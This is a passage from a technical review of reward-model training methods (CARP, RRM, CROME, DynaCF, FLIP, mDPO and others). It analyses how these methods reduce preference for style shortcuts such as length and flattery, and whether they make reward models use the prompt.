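*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the chosen response instead. Fixed rules shorten it, strip its formatting or tone down its wording, while the prompt and the rejected response stay the same. If these edits change the margin a lot, the method reduces the pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss, to a minimum of 0.1. It recalculates the weights throughout training. For a reward model with four billion parameters, the full method raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 73.1%, whereas computing the weights once before training lowered it to 66.4%. With the full method, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy on normal pairs also rose, from 74.4% to 78.2%, so the method did more than change how much weight the model gives to style.

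### A model without the shortcut can still ignore the prompt

*RRM* (Liu et al.) distinguishes a contextual signal, which captures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt, from artifacts of the responses. Removing an artifact does not add the contextual signal. If a reward model scores responses by length and formality, and all influence of length is removed, it still scores by formality and still prefers the terse definition of armed robbery under both the legal and the workshop prompt. The information about length is then zero, and so is I(prompt; margin | responses).

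Removing a shortcut can help indirectly, because the pairs it had already separated regain their weight in training and the model learns more from their other differences. Those could be differences in how well the responses suit the prompt, but they could equally be another shortcut that nobody has identified. To leave the prompt as the only thing to learn from, developers would have to remove every other feature that separates the responses, including qualities like correct arithmetic that deserve credit.

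Many of the named features are also good or bad only in relation to a prompt. "Yes, you are right" is flattery if the user is wrong and a fair answer if the user is right. A list should nearly always win when the user asked for one, so a 50% win rate for lists is ideal only when the prompt doesn't affect which format is better. DynaCF's rules strip numbering from a response without checking whether the prompt asked for it. If the prompt did and only the chosen response was numbered, a good reward model's margin should shrink after the edit. A shift of 0.9 points is enough to reduce the pair to the minimum weight, so the method would nearly discard an example that could have taught the model to use the prompt.

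## Scoring a response by how well the prompt can be reconstructed from it

While DIR and PRISM start from a list of unwanted features, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu et al., 2026) starts from the prompt. A response that addresses its prompt should contain enough information to roughly reconstruct it, whereas padding and flattery would fit almost any prompt. The paper's method, CARP, measures how well a simple predictor can recover the prompt from the response and includes that measure in the Bradley-Terry loss.

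### From a response back to its prompt

CARP assumes that a response has two causes. The first is the intent behind the prompt, w, which also determines the prompt. The second is a set of artifacts, z, such as length or an agreeable tone, which are independent of the intent but can influence which response people prefer. CARP treats a language model's internal representation of the response as a sum, f(w) + g(z). If z is independent of w, anything in the response that helps predict the prompt must come from w. Researchers therefore don't have to name the artifacts in advance, and a numbered list counts as part of the intent if the prompt asked for one.

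To compute the measure, CARP first takes the response's internal state from layer 14 of Llama-3-8B, near the middle of the network. A sparse autoencoder then re-expresses this state as a long list of features, keeps the few strongest and sets the rest to zero. Call the result u(y). Finally, a linear decoder predicts e(x), an embedding of the prompt, which is a list of numbers that summarises its meaning:

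predicted embedding = L u(y) + b.

The matrix L and the vector b are chosen to minimise the squared error over many prompts and responses. The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) is the reconstruction error that remains,

s(x, y) = error between e(x) and L u(y) + b,

so, despite the name, a lower score means a better match.

The best decoder learned from four responses to each prompt, including rewrites in different styles. If a question about tacos had only one response, and that response was gushing, the decoder could learn to associate gushing with tacos. Four responses in different styles share the same target, so a feature that varies among them is little help in predicting that target. Averaging four independent disturbances of equal size also gives a result that is typically half the size of a single disturbance.

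Lu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the fitted decoder comes close to the one that style-free responses would have produced. The proof requires that style rarely changes which features survive the sparse step. Suppose the weakest surviving feature would lead the strongest discarded one by at least δ if there were no style, and style disturbs each of n features by about σ. The chance of a change is then at most

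2n × exp(−δ² / 8σ²).

With 30,000 features and a lead of 10σ, this bound is 0.22, so the guarantee requires a very clear separation. Another theorem, about the prediction for one new response, gives a bound with a term proportional to σ√n that more training data does not reduce. Style may therefore still affect the score of a single response even when the decoder is nearly free of it.

### A loss that shifts the margin

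The decoder stays fixed while the reward model trains. For each pair, the new loss is

−log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k × [s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)]),

where k sets the strength of the extra term. If the chosen response has the lower error, the term is negative and the reward model needs a wider margin to reach the same loss. If the chosen response has the higher error, a narrower margin will do.

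A substitution gives the optimum. Define f(x, y) = r(x, y) + k × s(x, y). The expression inside the sigmoid is then f(x, chosen) − f(x, rejected), so the new loss is just the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for f. The best f is whatever reward ordinary training would have found, and therefore

best r(x, y) = ordinary reward − k × s(x, y).

This holds up to a prompt offset, and only if the network is flexible enough to represent the difference.

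If labellers would prefer the chosen response in a pair 80% of the time, the ordinary margin is 1.39. The nine-billion-parameter model used k = 64,000, so if the chosen response's error is lower by 0.0001, the extra term is −6.4. At a margin of 1.39, this raises the loss on the recorded label from 0.22 to 5.02, and the best margin becomes 1.39 + 6.4 = 7.79. If the chosen response's error is instead higher by 0.0001, the best margin is 1.39 − 6.4 = −5.01, so the reward model should rank the response that most people prefer below the other one.

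Such small differences in error are probably common. A threshold of 0.005 on the difference excluded only about 7% of the training pairs as extreme cases, and a difference just below this threshold shifts the margin by nearly 320. The decoder would therefore determine most rankings at the optimum in the proof. The trained model cannot have come close to this optimum, because it ranks most test pairs correctly, which the decoder alone does not do.

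The term changes the weight of each pair in the gradient to sigmoid(−margin − k × difference in error). At a margin of 0, a pair has a weight of 0.998 if the chosen response has the lower error by 0.0001, and 0.002 if it has the higher error by the same amount. With such a large k, the loss mostly keeps the pairs where the decoder agrees with the label and nearly discards the others. The pairs it keeps also retain almost their full weight even after their margins have grown enough that ordinary training would give them little weight. This could improve or harm a reward model for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and a control run with the errors shuffled among the pairs would show how much of the effect comes from the decoder.

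### A decoder that detects style but not preference

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 pairs from RewardBench 2, divided among helpfulness, mathematics and safety. In one test, the decoder had to give a lower error to the chosen response than to a longer or more sycophantic rewrite with the same content. In the other, the chosen response had to get a lower error than the rejected one.

| Decoder | Chosen against rewrite | Chosen against rejected |
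|---|---|---|
| 20,000 training examples | 79.3% | 48.3% |
| 80,000 training examples | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| 20,000, with several responses per prompt | 87.7% | 48.7% |
| Several responses, no sparse features | 74.7% | 60.0% |

The extra responses helped more than the larger dataset did. The sparse features mattered most for helpfulness, where accuracy against rewrites was 86% with them and 51% without.

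The 87.7% is good evidence that the score penalises padding and flattery, but odd evidence that it measures prompt intent. The rewrites have the same content as the originals, so a decoder that had eliminated style would give both versions nearly the same error and would be right about half the time. In one example, a plain answer to whether tacos are Mexican has an error of 0.7713 and a gushing rewrite has 0.7767. The difference is tiny, but multiplied by 64,000 it comes to 346, which is enough to pass the threshold. The score therefore penalises style even when the prompt stays the same.

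The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.0095 between the score and response length. This is consistent with the rewrite test, because a correlation calculated across prompts can hide a difference between two responses to the same prompt, as it can with PRISM.

The near-50% accuracy on chosen and rejected responses is harder to reconcile with the method. CARP's justification assumes that a good label usually agrees with the decoder. The paper argues that the update should be larger when the two agree, because it goes in the right direction, and smaller when they conflict, because the labeller may have responded to an artifact. Yet the decoder disagrees with the label about half the time. On the 70,000 training pairs, chosen responses had slightly lower errors on average, but the error distributions for chosen and rejected responses almost coincide. This is compatible with the near-50%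 accuracy, which was measured on 300 pairs and has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the true agreement could be a little above half.

Lu and colleagues regard 50% as the ideal result because a signal that merely copied the labels would add nothing to them. That is true, but a coin toss would also score 50%. The decoder's performance on the rewrites distinguishes it from a coin toss, but that test measures style. In mathematics, the decoder favoured the chosen response in only 47% of pairs. A correct solution having a higher error than a wrong one is no reason to suspect the label, but the loss still treats the pair as suspect.

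### Why refusals look off topic

Refusals violate the assumption more severely. If a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock and the response is "I can't help with that", that reply gives almost no sign that the prompt was about locks. A response with full instructions makes the prompt easy to reconstruct. The harmful response therefore has the lower reconstruction error, and the extra term favours it.

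Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained a language model that reads text from right to left, so that it can estimate the probability of a prompt given a response:

P(prompt | response) = P(response | prompt) × P(prompt) / P(response).

A stock refusal is likely under many prompts, so P(response) is large and the probability of any one prompt given the refusal is small. If 1,000 equally common prompts all receive the same refusal equally often, and no others do, each has a probability of 0.001 given the refusal. The outcome is similar for CARP's decoder, which predicts an embedding instead of a probability. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average embedding of all the prompts that receive the refusal, which may be far from the embedding of any particular prompt. A refusal that mentions locks would score higher than a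 stock refusal.

CARP deals with this by dropping the extra term when the gap between the two errors passes the threshold τ, leaving the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for that pair. The two-billion-parameter model shows how much depends on this safeguard:

| Training | Safety | Reasoning | All RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.24% | 66.18% | 72.46% |
| CARP, τ = 0.005 | 79.05% | 71.56% | 74.54% |
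| CARP, τ = 0.01 | 77.57% | 69.46% | 73.13% |
| CARP, τ = 1 | 65.68% | 64.43% | 66.83% |

With τ = 1, the threshold almost never switches the term off. Safety accuracy then falls by more than 17 points, and overall accuracy is well below that of ordinary training. The best threshold recovers most of the loss on Safety and raises Reasoning accuracy by seven points compared with τ = 1. Refusals can't directly explain this gain on Reasoning, so large gaps in error seem unreliable in other cases too.

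The threshold is crude because it depends on the size of the gap and not on whether the request is harmful. If a refusal has only a slightly higher error than a harmful answer, the gap stays below the threshold, and the term can still shift the margin by hundreds of points. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026), which also scores responses by reconstructing the prompt, leaves safety out of its tests for the same reason. It suggests reversing the signal for harmful requests, so that a response loses score if it reveals the request. Knowing when to reverse the signal is difficult. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, reports that 490 of the benchmark's 740 Safety pairs favour a refusal, but the other 250 favour answering a harmless question that contains an alarming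 word.

### Where the RewardBench gain comes from

For the nine-billion-parameter model, CARP raised accuracy over all RewardBench pairs from 83.22% to 86.83%. Multiplying each category's change by the number of pairs that Lambert and colleagues list shows where the improvement occurred:

| Category | Pairs | Ordinary | CARP | Net change in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 96.37% | 94.69% | −6 |
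| Chat Hard | 456 | 63.37% | 68.86% | +25 |
| Safety | 740 | 89.73% | 88.24% | −11 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 82.88% | 89.87% | +100 |
| All | 2,985 | 83.22% | 86.83% | +108 |

Nearly all of the net gain is in mathematics and code. Each of these pairs contains a correct and a wrong answer to the same problem, so both answers are normally on topic. The decoder could not separate correct answers from wrong ones in its own mathematics test, so CARP probably did not improve Reasoning by detecting which answer matched the prompt. A more plausible explanation is that CARP rewards padding less. In the mathematics pairs, the correct answer is a reference solution and the wrong one comes from a language model, so the two probably differ in style as well as correctness. The filtering effect of the loss may also explain the gain.

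Chat Hard provides better evidence about relevance. In about half of its pairs, the rejected response was written for a prompt similar to the one shown, so it reads well but answers the wrong request. A reward model that compares each response with the prompt should do better on these pairs. Chat Hard accuracy rose by 5.5 points for the larger model and 4.2 for the smaller, but it is unclear from the category results how much of the rise came from these pairs.

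The overall gain is less impressive because the reported models use the value of k that did best on RewardBench itself, which somewhat favours CARP in the comparison with ordinary training. RRM, which adds mismatched responses to the training data, also came close to CARP at the larger size, with 85.93%, and beat it at the smaller size, with 75.51% to 74.54%.

CARP had a small effect on best-of-N selection, in which the reward models chose among eight responses to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt. It raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.31% to 49.94%, while the raw win rate stayed at 40.99%. The only measured improvement was that its choices won just as often while being slightly shorter, averaging 1,611 characters compared with 1,667 for ordinary training.

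### Lengthened and off-topic rewrites

A more direct test used three rewrites of each chosen response. The first was longer but stayed on topic, the second was a shortened version of the first, and the third was longer and drifted off topic. For example, the third rewrite of an answer about why the Kardashians are famous goes on to discuss social media and the blurring of public and private life.

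With ordinary training, the larger model preferred the shortened version to the lengthened one in only 24.6% of cases. With CARP, it did so in 48.0%, close to an even split. Between the two long versions, it preferred the one that stayed on topic in 50.0% of cases with ordinary training and 64.2% with CARP. On the same comparison, CARP raised the smaller model's rate from 39.8% to 56.4%.

These results show a weaker preference for length and probably a greater sensitivity to relevance. The change in sensitivity to relevance is hard to isolate because the off-topic version of the Kardashian answer is also longer. A model that stops rewarding length would score the on-topic version higher more often, even if its scores depended no more on the prompt than before. Cutting both versions to the same length would remove this confound.

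### A topic bonus or a better use of the prompt

Whether CARP teaches a reward model to use the prompt depends on what the decoder can recover. Let p1 and p2 be the prompt embeddings that it predicts from two responses, and take the error to be the squared distance that the decoder learned to minimise. At the optimum, the extra term adds this amount to the reward margin:

2k × e(x)·(p1 − p2) − k × (‖p1‖² − ‖p2‖²).

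The size of the prompt's own embedding cancels, as a prompt offset should. The second part is the same for every prompt, so it could include a general penalty on style. The first part changes with the prompt, so in principle CARP does more than give all relevant responses the same bonus.

Suppose the embeddings for the two explanations of armed robbery have just two numbers, one for the topic and one for the audience. The legal prompt is (1, 1) and the workshop prompt is (1, −1). If the decoder recovers some of the audience from the writing, it might predict (1, 0.5) from the terse definition and (1, −0.5) from the casual explanation. The squared errors are then 0.25 and 2.25 under the legal prompt, and 2.25 and 0.25 under the workshop prompt, so the extra term favours the right response both times. If the decoder recovers only the topic, it predicts (1, 0) from both responses. Their errors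 are then equal under either prompt, and the term contributes nothing to the margin.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence about which case is more typical. Their method, FLIP, asks a language model to guess the instruction behind a response and scores the response by how many words the guess shares with the real instruction. On RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses and guessing scores 25%, FLIP's average accuracy with 13 small models was:

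| Category | FLIP |
|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 59.6% |
| Factuality | 27.9% |
| Mathematics | 27.2% |
| Precise instructions | 23.3% |

Reconstruction detected responses to the wrong question but was close to useless for the other three kinds of judgement. It can occasionally catch a factual error. For example, if a response names the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States, the guessed question may be about China. More often, a wrong answer leads to the same guessed question as a right one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in SAS, which may favour a response that is on topic but false.

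A single embedding may also lose detail that matters. When Wang and colleagues compared the guessed and real instructions by whole-text embeddings instead of shared words, average accuracy across four models fell from 37.4% to 27.7%. A request for three causes of the French Revolution and a request for an overview of its causes have similar embeddings, although they call for different answers. CARP uses a different embedding and decoder, so its loss of detail may differ.

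Some forms of reconstruction can capture more than the prompt's topic. Yin and colleagues chose among solutions to mathematics problems by combining the usual probability of the response given the prompt with the probability of the prompt given the response. Accuracy rose by up to 6.6% on one competition test and 15% on another. Their right-to-left model assigns a probability to every token of the prompt, so a changed number can affect the score. CARP's linear decoder has much less capacity to capture such details.

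Any reward for reconstruction also creates a new shortcut of repeating the prompt in the response. Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into rejected responses and found that FLIP lost accuracy, although it still did better than language models asked to judge the responses directly. A reward model trained with CARP could learn to favour responses that restate the question, since this should lower the reconstruction error without improving the answer. Choosing among eight ordinary responses would reveal little of this weakness, but reinforcement learning would be a much harder test because the language model could learn to restate the question every time.

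## Training on exchanged responses and changed prompts

CARP changes the loss, but every response in its reward-model training data still appears under a single prompt, so a model that scores the responses alone can fit the data as well as one that also uses the prompt. Other methods change the data. Some place a response under a prompt it was not written for and label it as rejected. Others keep two relevant responses and change the prompt so that the preference between them reverses.

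A reward model must do different things to fit these two kinds of data. In the table below, m and n are the fixed margins of a model that scores responses without using the prompt, and topic matching adds 5 points to the score of any on-topic response.

| Responses (first, second) | Prompt | Correct margin | Responses alone | Topic matching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread answer, tax answer | Bread question | Positive | m | +5 |
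| Bread answer, tax answer | Tax question | Negative | m | −5 |
| Terse definition of armed robbery, casual explanation | Legal | Positive | n | 0 |
| Terse definition of armed robbery, casual explanation | Workshop | Negative | n | 0 |

A model that scores the responses without using the prompt gives each pair the same margin under both prompts. The correct margin changes sign between prompts, so the model fails on both pairs. Topic matching is enough to rank the bread and tax answers correctly, but it can't rank the armed-robbery pair, because both responses are on topic under both prompts. Training on exchanged responses therefore forces a reward model to use the prompt, but only reversed preferences force it to change how it ranks two relevant answers.

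### Borrowed responses in RRM

RRM (Liu et al., 2024) starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In this graph, the prompt and the two responses together determine a contextual signal, while the responses alone determine artifacts such as length or bold type. The contextual signal affects the preference label, and the artifacts may affect it too. If they don't, they should not help predict the label once the contextual signal is known. RRM adds training pairs in which artifacts help less with this prediction.

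The method shuffles the dataset twice to match each prompt with two random others. The three prompts have six responses in total, which form 15 possible pairs under the original prompt. One is the original pair. Eight combine one of the prompt's own responses with a response from another prompt, and the method labels the prompt's own response as preferred, even if labellers had originally rejected it. The remaining six contain only responses from the other two prompts, and the method labels them as ties.

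No score that depends on the response alone can fit the eight labelled pairs. Across the whole dataset, each response wins four of these comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Its score is therefore added four times and subtracted four times in the sum of all the margins, so the margins average zero. A negative margin raises the Bradley-Terry loss more than an equal positive margin lowers it, so the average loss can't fall below 0.69, the value for guessing. This argument applies only when each response has a single score. The main RRM experiments used a pairwise ranker, which takes the prompt and both responses together and picks one response. Such a model could in principle memorise each pair separately.

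A model can still fit all 14 added pairs without judging anything except the topic. Suppose that

r(x, y) = 5 + g(y) if y is on topic for x, and r(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

The two bread answers then score 7 and 6 under the bread question, as before, and both score 0 under the tax question. This model scores tied responses equally, ranks on-topic responses above off-topic ones, and fits the original pairs as well as g does. Yet its margin for the armed-robbery pair is the same under the legal and workshop prompts. A prompt-swap test with randomly drawn prompts would also be misleading. The margins would drop to zero under nearly all of them, so the model would look highly sensitive to the prompt.

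### What RRM's filter kept

The full procedure would add 9.8 million pairs to the original 700,000. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinarily trained ranker on a random half of the added pairs and kept a pair only if the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label, with ties labelled 0.5. The final training set had 2.4 million examples, so they kept about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million candidates. The ordinary ranker was already close to the right answer on the other two thirds. Many of the pairs they kept are probably ties, since released reward models can usually detect when a response belongs to another prompt but have not been trained to treat two irrelevant responses equally.

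The filter also changes the balance of artifacts such as length. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the RRM training data, chosen responses were slightly shorter than rejected ones on average. A ranker biased toward longer responses makes its mistakes on pairs where the longer response should lose or tie, and the filter keeps those pairs. RRM therefore corrects for length bias more strongly than random exchanges would.

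A ranker built on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it improved its RewardBench average from 80.61% to 84.15%. Chat Hard rose from 51.54% to 65.57% and Safety from 78.54% to 83.90%, while Reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. The rise in Chat Hard is expected if the ranker matches topics better, since many of that category's rejected responses answer a different prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why Reasoning did not improve but not why it fell by about four points. A two-billion-parameter ranker showed similar but smaller changes, with its average rising by 1.2 points.

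The language models changed more than the benchmark scores did:

| Use of the ranker | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, ordinary | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64, RRM | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| DPO, ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| DPO, ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| DPO, RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

ODIN, which only separates length from quality, accounts for nearly 15 of the 19 points that RRM gained in the corrected win rate after DPO, so most of that gain does not require better use of the prompt. RRM kept a higher raw win rate than ODIN, which suggests that RRM removed more than a length bias. Liu and colleagues also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in a tenth of the chosen training responses. Best-of-N selection was then less likely to pick responses beginning with that phrase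 when it used RRM than when it used the ordinary ranker.

These results are evidence that the topic-gate model does not fully describe what RRM learns. All the candidates in best-of-64 selection answer the same prompt, so a perfect gate would not have changed their ranking. Training on irrelevant responses evidently changed how the ranker judged relevant ones, presumably because the network uses the same internal features for both.

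The ties made little difference. Without them, the corrected win rate after DPO fell from 52.49% to 51.73%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 8.31 to 8.44.

RRM's labels are least convincing for harmful requests. If a user asks for help with a burglary and the rejected response provides it, RRM labels that response as better than a harmless response taken from another prompt. The harmless response may be a stock refusal, which would also be a suitable answer to the burglary request.

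### Rewritten answers and ties in CROME

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, which also uses ties under irrelevant prompts. It replaces RRM's comparisons between a relevant response and one borrowed from another prompt with comparisons that use rewritten answers. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first names five attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality. It then rewrites answers from the dataset to be better or worse on one attribute while changing as little else as possible, and the better version is labeled as preferred.

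These rewritten pairs teach the reward model which qualities to reward. An answer that adds 17 and 25 to get 42 is preferred to the same answer with a total of 32, but no such pair favours padding. This addresses a problem with methods that shrink everything constant across prompts, which penalise correct arithmetic along with length. The pairs don't require the model to use the prompt, since each rewrite still appears under only one prompt.

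No rewrite changes exactly one thing, however. An answer with more facts also tends to be longer, and a reward model could learn the length. CROME therefore takes both original and rewritten pairs, places them under an unrelated question and labels them ties. The loss for a tie is

−½ × [log sigmoid(margin) + log sigmoid(−margin)],

which is lowest when the margin is zero. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign that would reward large margins, presumably a misprint.) Under the unrelated question, the extra facts and the extra length both stop counting. The facts regain their credit under the original question, and so, unfortunately, does any length that came with them. The ties help only if the network, like RRM's ranker, carries some of what it learns from irrelevant prompts over to relevant ones.

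Ties also constrain the model less strongly than RRM's labelled exchanges do. Suppose a pair appears once under its own prompt with a normal label and once under an irrelevant prompt as a tie. A model that judges the responses alone must give the pair the same margin both times, and the best such margin is log 3, or about 1.10. Its margins would shrink, but it would still rank every original pair correctly. Its average loss would be about 0.56, compared with a minimum of 0.35 for a model that uses the prompt, so minimizing the loss favours using the prompt.

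Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 pairs. CROME generates roughly ten rewritten pairs and one tie for each original, and a filter like RRM's reduces the total to about 3.5 times the original data. They also retrained RRM on the same dataset. With Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, the RewardBench results over three runs were:

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
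|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.26% | 58.85% | 69.30% | 91.17% | 79.14% |
| RRM | 97.21% | 69.15% | 73.13% | 94.35% | 83.46% |
| CROME | 96.28% | 65.83% | 84.05% | 95.70% | 85.46% |

RRM again improved on Chat Hard, but this time its Reasoning score also rose, so exchanging responses does not always lower Reasoning. CROME's lead over RRM comes entirely from Safety. RRM did better than CROME on Chat Hard here and with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, as its direct training to reject off-topic responses would suggest, but CROME did better with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the three Gemma-2-9B-IT models scored almost the same, at 74.60%, 74.75% and 74.00%.

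An ablation compared several sources of ties. Two kept the original prompt. One of these tied an answer with a paraphrase of itself, and the other tied the preferred answer with a version of the rejected one improved to the same quality. Adding either kind beat training on rewritten pairs alone. So did adding ties under irrelevant prompts, which gave the best average on RewardBench and the best result on Chat Hard. The quality-matched ties did best on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench items in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding quotation marks. Changing the prompt thus seems to add something that editing the responses does not, but the advantage depends on the test.

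Some of CROME's improvement may come from Gemini's judgement rather than the structure of the data. When the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT did the rewriting instead, the lead of pairwise CROME over pairwise RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Having Gemini label the same number of ordinary pairs would have been a useful control.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the pairwise rankers to choose among candidate responses to harmful prompts. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response rose less with CROME (from 32.2% to 39.4%) than with the ordinary ranker (from 32.8% to 42.1%).

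### True and false continuations of web text

Training on exchanged responses doesn't require human preferences. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut passages of mathematical web text in two and treated the first part as the prompt and the second as the response. They used the Bradley-Terry loss to train the reward model to score each prompt's true continuation above the continuations of the other passages in the batch. A batch of 32 passages provides 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

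Each continuation is preferred in 31 of these comparisons and rejected in 31, so a model that judges continuations alone can't get its average loss below 0.69 on any batch. The model has to use the prompt to do better, but the data contain no direct information about quality, since every false continuation is a good continuation of another prompt.

Training on 11 million tokens still raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, with gains of up to 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. These figures are flattering because they compare the trained model with the same model before any reward training, and because Fan and colleagues report the highest point that each learning curve reached on the test set.

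The gain depended heavily on how difficult the false continuations were. It was 7.7 points when passages could break mid-sentence, but only 0.8 when every break had to fall between sentences. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the second procedure discarding text in a way that leaves each batch with passages from unrelated sources, which are easy to tell apart. The first procedure leaves many neighbouring passages from the same source in one batch. Topic matching can't separate two passages from the same page about quadratic equations, so the model has to check which one follows from the prompt. Grammar may also help, however, because a continuation that starts mid-sentence has to complete that sentence.

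Their loss includes a penalty on squared scores, partly to stop the prompt offset from drifting. For fixed margins, this penalty is smallest when the true continuation's score is as far above zero as the average false one is below it. The penalty raised the improvement in best-of-N selection on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 2.8 points to 5.4. Prompt offsets don't affect best-of-N selection, so this benefit must come from the penalty's other effect, discouraging extreme margins.

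### The same two responses with the preference reversed

Pitis and colleagues built the preference-reversal data on which the standard HH reward model did badly in the AttnRM experiments. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamin C and the history of the topping, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first is better if the user is a pupil writing for a nutrition class, and the second is better if the user is preparing for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts, responses and contexts, and people agreed with its labels in at least 95% of a sample of 100. The dataset has 10,167 such pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Each comes in two versions, one with a scenario as the context and one with a short criterion.

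Without the context, every model they tested scored between 49% and 53%. With it, the results were:

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, a released reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM after further training | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The released model did much better than the AttnRM comparison would suggest. A pair ranked correctly in only one context counts as half correct, so Mistral RM's accuracy of 74.9% means that it ranked at least about half of the pairs correctly in both contexts. The standard HH model, by comparison, reversed only 19% of its rankings. Reward models evidently vary a great deal in how much their rankings depend on the prompt.

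The further training used about 34,000 examples, a mixture of reversal pairs and UltraFeedback. Some of what the model learned carried over to other data. Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, where the context is a system prompt, and from 81.8% to 83.8% on RewardBench without added context.

A harsher test added an instruction stating that the user wants bad examples and that poor responses should be rated higher. A model that follows this instruction should mostly disagree with the ordinary labels. On Preference Bench, agreement with those labels fell from 50.5% before the extra training to 29.3% after it. On Chatbot Arena conversations, agreement fell from 64.8% to 51.8%, so the model no longer favoured the good responses but had not learned to favour the bad ones.

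The difficulty of a reversal pair depends on how its two contexts differ. In the pizza example, the nutrition scenario and the better response both mention nutrition, so a model can still choose correctly by matching topics, though the topic is narrower, and doesn't need a subtle judgement about the reader. Pitis and colleagues made the data easy on purpose, to avoid ambiguous labels. The armed-robbery pair, from the benchmark RMGAP, is harder to match by topic because its responses differ in tone, not subject. Variety among the contexts also matters. In Mao and colleagues' adversarial-prompt test, reversals that all used the same kind of length instruction led a small model to favour the wrong responses in general. Pitis and colleagues' contexts are far more varied, but they are synthetic, mostly in English and limited to single-turn conversations.

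### One response under two images

A related method changes the context but scores only one response. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found that DPO on questions about images worked about as well when they removed every image from the preference data. This was a year before the similar finding about reward models for images by Li and colleagues. Their remedy adds a comparison between the original image m and a damaged version m′, with the same question q and the same chosen response:

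loss = −log sigmoid(r(m, q, chosen) − r(m′, q, chosen)).

DPO has no separate reward model, so r is β × log(π / π_ref), which measures how much more probable a response has become since the start of training. A third term in the loss pushes r above zero for the chosen response, because DPO can otherwise widen the margin while making both responses less probable.

The difference inside the sigmoid is the drop in the chosen response's reward when the image changes, not a reward margin between two responses. An ordinary reward model trained on this loss could add the same offset to every score under an intact image and leave all its rankings unchanged. A language model can't make every response more probable in this way, because its probabilities must add up to one for each image and question. But it could still lower the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by the same factor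 under the damaged image and shift that probability to other responses, so the loss doesn't guarantee that the margin between the two changes.

In practice the method worked well. The table gives results for Bunny, a three-billion-parameter model, on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 0 to 6 and checks them for invented details:

| Training | Score | Answers with invented details |
|---|---|---|
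| None | 2.11 | 58% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| mDPO without the image comparison | 2.36 | 53% |
| mDPO without the third term | 2.50 | 48% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% |

The improvement was largest on questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17. These questions are a good test of whether a model uses the image, because the text alone points to the wrong answer. But on another benchmark, AMBER, the share of relevant objects that the answers mentioned fell from 74.1% to 67.4%.

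As with web text, models learned more from close alternatives than from random ones. Training with a crop of the original image gave a score of 2.96, compared with 2.81 for an unrelated image. On a second test, which checked for invented objects, 27.0% of answers contained errors with the crop and 40.7% with the unrelated image. Wang and colleagues explain that an unrelated image is too easy to identify. The same probably applies to written prompts. An answer about bread is obviously wrong for a question about tax, so a model that learns to reject it learns little about which of two answers about bread suits a beginner.

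### Comparisons between different prompts

Sun and colleagues also compare across prompts, but leave each response under its own. Their annotator might decide whether the bread answer serves the bread question better than the tax answer serves the tax question. The loss is

−log sigmoid(r(x1, y1) − r(x2, y2)), with y1 preferred.

Prompt offsets don't cancel here, because the score difference includes c(x1) − c(x2). Training can therefore determine the offsets relative to each other and make scores comparable between prompts, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training does not do. However, this training still doesn't require the margin between two responses to the same prompt to depend on that prompt.

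The argument for comparing responses across prompts is that it produces more accurate labels. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator is more likely to be right when the true values of two responses are further apart. In one of their examples, the values for a single prompt follow a normal distribution, and 67.5% of labels are correct. If the average value also differs between prompts, with three times the variance found within a prompt, comparing across prompts raises the share of correct labels to 77.8%. But part of the additional information is about which prompts tend to get good answers, which does not help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

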